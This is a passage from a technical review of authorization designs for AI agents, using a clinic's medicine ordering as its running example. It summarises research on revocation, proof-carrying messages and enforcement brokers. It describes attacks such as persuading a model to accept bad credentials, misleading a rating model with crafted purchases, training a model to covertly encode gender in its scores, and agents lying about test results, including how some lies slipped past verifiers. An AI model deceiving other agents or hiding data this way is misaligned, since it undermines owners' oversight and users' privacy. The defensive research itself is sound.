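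The clinic can lock its own records but not the regulator's. For such cases Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. After checking the approval, the organisation that controls it issues the reservation, and the service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same operation.

A reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the approval behind it does not. If it lasts for *τ* and each organisation's clock is within *ε* of the true time, a revoked approval can still take effect for up to

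*τ* + 2*ε*

after the reservation was issued. With a ten-second reservation and clocks within half a second, that is 11 seconds. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes more permitted actions fail. With 16 client programs working in parallel on separate records, about 96% of actions finished within a tenth of a second, and at least 99.69% did so within three tenths.

Reservations limit the number of actions as well as the time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that the harm from a revoked time-limited credential grows with the agent's speed times the credential's lifetime. An agent that places two orders a minute on a one-hour permission could place up to 120 orders after the permission is revoked. A permission that ends after five orders limits the agent to five, however fast it works.

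If a regulator publishes only a status list and issues no reservations, the clinic's ordering service can check its stored copy of the list in the same operation that places the order. This reduces *g* almost to zero, but the delays *d*, *P* and *T* remain.

### Missing facts, bypasses and queued orders

Santos-Grueiro supports the design with computer-checked proofs that every change had a complete, current justification when the service made it, and that nobody can use a reservation twice. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the design, not the software from the experiments. They also assume that the policy lists every fact that matters and that every protected change passes through the service.

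The first assumption is hard to meet. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their policy did not mention, including a role granted after its approval had expired. Their check of particular facts let through all five every time. Shu's mechanism made no errors on the facts it represented, but it let through 25% of the 2,560 attacks in a test suite other researchers wrote.

Whether a permission is still valid can depend on facts outside the credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a permission to buy one item, which two agents could each use if the service checked them separately. The agent itself may also have changed since the approval. According to *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), authorization rules need to specify whether an old permission still applies after the agent gets a new model, tool or memory. The clinic, for instance,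 would have to decide whether a spending limit it set for one model still applies after an update.

The second assumption fails if the agent has another way to act. *Guarded Commits* (2026) warns that no such barrier can be enforced when the agent's process holds a credential broad enough to let it act directly. The password to a supplier's web shop would be enough to bypass the barrier, so a credential broker should keep it from the agent.

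Revocation can also come too late for work already under way. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a task that has queued a message and made a reservation with another provider. The task's owner then cancels it, revokes its token and sees the process end, but the provider can still act on the message. In their small test suite, neither cancellation alone nor retiring the permission at its source stopped such delayed actions. The actions stopped only when the receiving service also refused anything that relied on the old permission. If a clinic schedules a monthly delivery in November, its ordering service should therefore check the licence again before releasing each shipment request, because the December request may otherwise leave the queue with no agent involved.

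## Which parts of the decision should the model keep?

The mitigations for the four failures share a design. The model proposes an action, such as placing an order or sending a document, and ordinary code carries it out only if the owner's rules allow it. If *P* is the set of actions the model proposes and *A* is the set the rules allow, the actions that actually happen are

*E* = *P* ∩ *A*

A supplier that persuades the model can change *P* but cannot add anything to *A*, so an order on a revoked licence never reaches *E*. The model can still make bad choices within *A* that no credential check will catch, such as ordering twice what the clinic needs.

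The protection weakens when code needs the model's help to decide what *A* contains. If a licence has a condition written in prose, the model's reading determines whether the order is allowed. The clinic can limit the damage by letting the model's answer remove orders from *A* but never add them. An order then must pass every check in code and get a "yes" from the model. A wrong "yes" can still let through an order that breaks the condition, but not one that relies on a revoked licence.

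### Who does each step

The table applies this to the eight steps between receiving a licence and ordering, and to three related decisions.

| Step | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the format | Code | Models drop and misspell fields when they copy credentials |
| Obtain the issuer's key | Code, from a source that a person chose | The presenter must have no say in which key the verifier uses |
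| Check the signature | Code | A model cannot reliably do the arithmetic |
| Check control and freshness | Code | The step needs an unpredictable number and a signature check |
| Compare the dates | Code | A model has no clock |
| Look up revocation | Code | A model can skip the lookup, reuse an old answer or accept an excuse |
| Check that the issuer is trusted | A person in advance, then code | Nobody should make this judgment while negotiating with the party that gains from it |
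| Match the claims to the action | Code for coded fields, a model for prose, a person if the answer is "unclear" | Code cannot interpret prose |
| Decide whether the order needs a licence | Code, using the clinic's own product catalogue | A supplier could persuade a model that a medicine is a food supplement |
| Choose what to disclose | The owner sets limits, the model interprets the request, and code assembles the presentation | Models often reveal facts they know they should withhold |
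| Grant an exception | A person | Honest and dishonest suppliers make the same arguments |

The model keeps most of the work that makes an agent useful, such as finding suppliers, comparing their offers and negotiating prices.

### The case for leaving more to the model

Rules written in advance can't cover everything. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues let a credential carry claims as plain text, images or audio, which a model can both produce and interpret. Two organisations could then use each other's credentials without first agreeing on a shared set of fields. A supplier might present an inspector's signed report on its cold store. Code can check who signed the report, but finding out whether the store is suitable for vaccines requires reading it.

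Lists of trusted issuers have gaps too. During a shortage, the clinic may need to buy from a foreign supplier whose regulator is not on its list. A model could research the regulator and report to a pharmacist, but the pharmacist, not the model, would decide whether to add it to the list. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open how to identify trustworthy issuers. They suggest adapting eIDAS, an EU regulation that provides for shared lists of trusted issuers but was written for people and organisations rather than agents.

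They also wanted agents to be able to shorten a procedure when circumstances allowed. Code can provide some of this flexibility by offering several approved procedures and setting a minimum for each type of order. The model could then choose a procedure stricter than the minimum but not a lighter one. An unforeseen case would get the strictest procedure or go to a person, so some legitimate orders would take longer than if the model could improvise.

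### The TU Berlin redesign

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have code route credentials and presentations. The model would still start dialogues, decide which credentials to share under the owner's privacy policies, and interpret claims to decide whom to trust. They caution that their results depend strongly on their implementation and do not show that a model can never run such a procedure.

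With this change, models should no longer damage credentials in transit, because code passes on a file without rewriting it. Exchanges should also use fewer tokens, because the models would no longer have to copy out credentials in JSON, which takes many more tokens than ordinary prose.

Using code to route the messages would not by itself prevent skipped steps. Two models could still agree that one-way authentication is enough, and the code would deliver the credential that one of them then issues. To prevent this, the code also has to refuse to issue a credential until it has verified a presentation from each side. The published plan mentions routing but not this rule.

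The redesign does not address persuasion or over-disclosure, because the model would still interpret claims and decide what to disclose. Leaving disclosure to the model is the harder of the two to justify, because models in the privacy benchmarks often leaked information even after recognising it as private. The supplier could let the model select documents and have code reject any selection above the owner's maximum weight. If the model also interprets claims, a persuasive text can still mislead it, so its answer should be used only to block an order, not to approve one.

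### Misleading a model with authentic data

Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, tested a judgment of this kind. In their system, a language model issues "privately inferred credentials". Someone who writes reviews of espresso machines, for example, could prove her expertise to a website without showing it what she has bought. The system works as follows:

1. She gives the system access to her account with an online shop.

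2. The system fetches her purchase history directly from the shop, so she cannot edit it.

3. A model reads the history and rates her expertise.

4. The system signs the rating, the prompt and a description of the data source, and gives her the result as a verifiable credential.

Everything after the first step runs in a trusted execution environment, protected hardware that hides data from the computer's operator and can prove which program it ran. A website can therefore verify that a particular model produced the rating from genuine data, but not that the rating is right. Similarly, a medicines supplier could obtain a credential for experience with refrigerated products, which a model would infer from its delivery records.

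An applicant cannot invent purchases in this system, but she can mislead the model by making real ones. To simulate this, the researchers took 100 histories of 20 Amazon purchases, worth $550 on average, and asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rate each buyer's familiarity with electronics on a ten-point scale. A search program then added purchases from a set of candidates that included cheap electronics and other products with electronics-related words in their titles. It started with copies of the cheapest candidate and swapped in others that made the model less likely to give the right rating.

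| Budget for added purchases | Average error in the rating |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.45 points |
| $20 | 1.24 points |
| $100 | 1.75 points |

The first $20 added 0.79 points to the error, while the next $80 added only 0.51. When the researchers let the program inject any text, it could move the rating arbitrarily far at no cost. Requiring authentic data therefore limited the deception but did not prevent it.

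There is no objective measure of familiarity with electronics, so the researchers used ratings from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured how far the small model's rating was from the nearest one. Those three models disagreed by one or two points. The attack also counted errors in both directions, whereas a real applicant would want only a higher rating. Larger models would probably resist the attack better than this small one, but a better search could find more damaging purchases. The researchers suggest counting only older purchases, which would force a dishonest applicant to plan ahead.

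In a second experiment, the organisation asking for the credential trained the model to secretly encode private information in the rating. Ratings now ran from 0 to 100 and had to stay within five points of the original model's. The trained model was meant to end its ratings in 0 for women and 5 for men. Its ratings revealed the person's gender in only 55% to 65% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the five-point limit, a trained model revealed it in 97% to 100% of cases. Breckenridge and colleagues expect leaks to be easier if the model also explains its rating in free text. Restricting a model to "yes", "no" or "unclear" therefore protects private data as well as limiting what hidden instructions can do.

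The same paper also supports using code for every claim that code can compute. The best of eight small models found the highest price among 50 purchases only 83% of the time. Breckenridge and colleagues say that ordinary code suits such questions better.

### Proof-Carrying Messages

The result of a check has to reach the agent or program that acts on it. Suppose one of the clinic's agents tells another, "The tests on the new ordering software passed, and the pharmacist approved the purchase." The second agent has no evidence for this except the first agent's statement. The first agent's signature doesn't help, because an agent that lies can also sign the false statement.

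In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol in which messages include evidence that the sending agent did not write. A separate service called an attesting signer holds all the keys and keeps a log that the agent can't edit. Important tool calls run in another separate program, which reports the results directly to the signer. If the agent runs a tool itself, the signer records the result as the agent's own report, which can never prove a claim.

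The log uses a Merkle tree, which lets a receiver confirm that a record is in the log without seeing the other records. With four records, the signer computes their hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄ and combines them in pairs:

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄), *R* = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

It then signs *R*. To prove that the third record is in the log, the agent sends that record along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The receiver hashes the record, combines the result with *h*₄ and then with *h*₁₂, and checks that it gets *R*. The number of hashes sent grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20.

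When a message arrives, the receiver's software makes these checks:

1. A signer that the receiver already trusts signed the message on behalf of the agent named as its sender.

2. The request has the agreed format.

3. The message names this receiver, is recent and has not arrived before.

4. The sender has any authority that the request needs.

5. The records attached to each claim are in the signer's log and belong to the sender's own session.

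6. Those records establish what the claim states.

Each claim is then "proven", "unproven" or "failed". The receiver rejects the whole message if any claim has failed, and treats an unproven claim as only the sender's word.

Authority starts with a named person who approves exact terms, such as a refund of up to $200 on order 81 within the next hour. An agent may pass on this authority if the person allowed it, but only with the same or tighter limits. For example, if a pharmacist authorised an agent to buy up to 200 packs and let it delegate, that agent could authorise an assistant agent to buy 50 packs but not 300.

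Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages built from real software tests, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of these, 712 contained lies of 16 kinds. The receiver rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10 (1.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 2.6%). All ten cited real events that no longer reflected the current state. In five, software had passed its tests before a change made it fail, and in the other five, someone had since overwritten the file. A licence check at 11:30 would be out of date in the same way if the licence were revoked at noon.

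Before the test, Ghosh had set four targets:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Accept no lies | Missed: accepted 10 of 712 |
| Prove at least 99% of honest claims that have independent evidence | Missed: proved 76 of 78 (97.4%) |
| Leave every claim that rests only on the agent's own report unproven | Met: 72 of 72 |
| Get the same verdict from two separately written verifiers | Met: 926 of 926 |

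The receiver marked the other two honest claims as failed. In both cases, the agent had reached the website but received a "page not found" error. The log recorded only whether each request succeeded, so these errors looked like failures to reach the site.

In an earlier run, 23 of 687 lies had passed verification. Besides the ten with outdated evidence, seven exploited an internet address that different software reads differently, which let the agent appear to prove that it had contacted a computer it never reached. The other six used someone's approval of one request to support a different one, such as a $5 approval for a $50 refund. The protocol had left it to the receiver to compare the two requests. The two verifiers also disagreed on five messages because they handled an extremely large number differently. Ghosh fixed these three faults, but the problems with outdated evidence and "page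 not found" remain.

Another flaw in an early draft let an agent give an action a misleading name. The agent could ask a person to approve reading a file, call the action "refund-81-approved", and then present the approval as permission for a refund. The protocol now links each approval to the recorded action.

The protocol also rejected some truthful messages. Of 83 ordinary honest messages, it fully accepted 69, treated 12 as only the sender's word and rejected 2. Of 35 true messages with unusual spellings or number formats, it fully accepted only 5 and rejected 18. The protocol also increased the size of a message with one claim to 4 to 6 kilobytes, which is 7 to 13 times the usual size. Checking a message took about a millisecond, but an honest sender first had to wait about a second for the signer to update its signed log.

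Ghosh's models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712 of the lies. This is not an independent ranking, because Ghosh chose the lies and works for the company that developed Proof-Carrying Messages. Ghosh also built the models from the protocols' specifications instead of running their software. Most of the protocols were designed to identify a sender or authorise a payment, so it isn't surprising that they missed false claims about software tests. The comparison does show that authenticating a sender does not establish that its claims are true.

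The clinic would still need other protections. Anyone who obtained the signer's key could forge messages, approvals and records. People cannot revoke authority once they have granted it, and it can last up to 24 hours, so the ordering service would have to check for withdrawn approvals when it places the order. The protocol has four types of claim, covering tests, approvals, contacted websites and written files, but none for a valid licence. If the clinic added a licence claim, that claim could prove that a lookup had returned "valid", but not that the licence was still valid afterwards.

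### Agent frameworks and enforcement

Popular tools for building agents often leave enforcement to the developer. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assess such tools on the assumption that an attacker completely controls the model's output. They set eight requirements:

- Every permission can be traced to a person.
- Permissions can only narrow when one agent delegates to another.
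- A stolen access token does not work for anyone else.
- Tokens expire quickly.
- Keys change automatically.
- Revocations reach the systems that enforce them.
- A tamper-evident log records privileged actions.
- Software outside the model decides what the agent may do.

They consider the last requirement the most important, because a hijacked model that controls access can simply grant it.

The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default. MCP fully met the requirement for short-lived tokens and partly met several others. Half of the TU Berlin prototype ran on AutoGen, so a clinic that built its agent the same way would have to add its own block on orders.

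Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that checks every tool call against the permissions for the current task. It stopped all four types of attack they tried. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised assistant agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 when agents shared a broad credential. The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision.

These results mostly confirm that the code enforced its rules, since a token that permits two actions should allow only two. The tests used no live model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells similar protection, and they have not released the broker's code. A hijacked agent could still misuse its permissions. For example, if the clinic's agent may buy from any licensed supplier, someone could persuade it to choose the most expensive one.

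### Keeping private keys away from the model

An agent needs its private key to prove its identity, but the model never has to see that key. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping it in a separate program called a kernel. The agent's own software can request a signature from the kernel but cannot read the key. For testing, the operating system's file permissions may be enough to protect the key. Systems in regular use would store it in the operating system's keychain, and the most sensitive ones in protected hardware. An operator who revokes an agent's identity also revokes the identities of any agents it delegated work to.

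Zou and colleagues present a design but no measurements. As with a credential broker, a persuaded model could still misuse the key, for example by requesting a signature on a presentation that includes the staff record. The supplier's kernel should therefore apply the owner's disclosure limits before it signs anything.

A verifier also can't tell an agent's current condition from a protected key. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a challenge in which the agent provides evidence of its current context or workload before an interaction. The researchers report delays in the range of seconds, so a clinic might reserve this check for a new supplier or an unusually large order.

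### The four failures compared

The table brings together the main protection against each failure. Evidence is "indirect" if it comes from tests of something other than credentials.

| Failure | Main mitigation | Strength of the evidence | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a credential it should reject | The ordering tool refuses unless every check passes, using an issuer list that the agent cannot edit | Moderate but indirect: Louck and colleagues' rule stopped 130 of 131 attacks in package selection | Misread prose conditions, misclassified goods and orders placed outside the tool | Staff have to approve new issuers and handle exceptions, and some legitimate suppliers have to wait |
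| Over-disclosure | Code assembles presentations within the owner's limits, and a broker holds bearer secrets | Weak for credentials: Shahriar and colleagues found fewer leaks when a task did not require the private fact, but did not test this mitigation | Unnecessary requests that fall within the limits, and disclosures through clicks | Owners have to set and update the limits, and unusual requests need a person |
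| Policy drift | Versioned code applies the policy, and any remaining model judgment starts from the full policy | Moderate but indirect: restoring a rule after each summary cut violations from 30% to 0% in Chen's tests | Errors in the policy code, and varying answers from a model that supplies its inputs | Staff have to maintain the code and repeat tests after model updates |
| Omitted expiry and revocation checks | One tool runs every check and fails closed, and the ordering service checks again as it places the order | Moderate for the second check, but indirect: Shu's mechanism blocked all 4,403 invalid actions in a simulation. No measured rate of skipped licence lookups | Licences revoked since the latest status list, for up to 28 hours in the clinic example | With three hours of outages a month and no stored list, about 4 in 1,000 orders wait |
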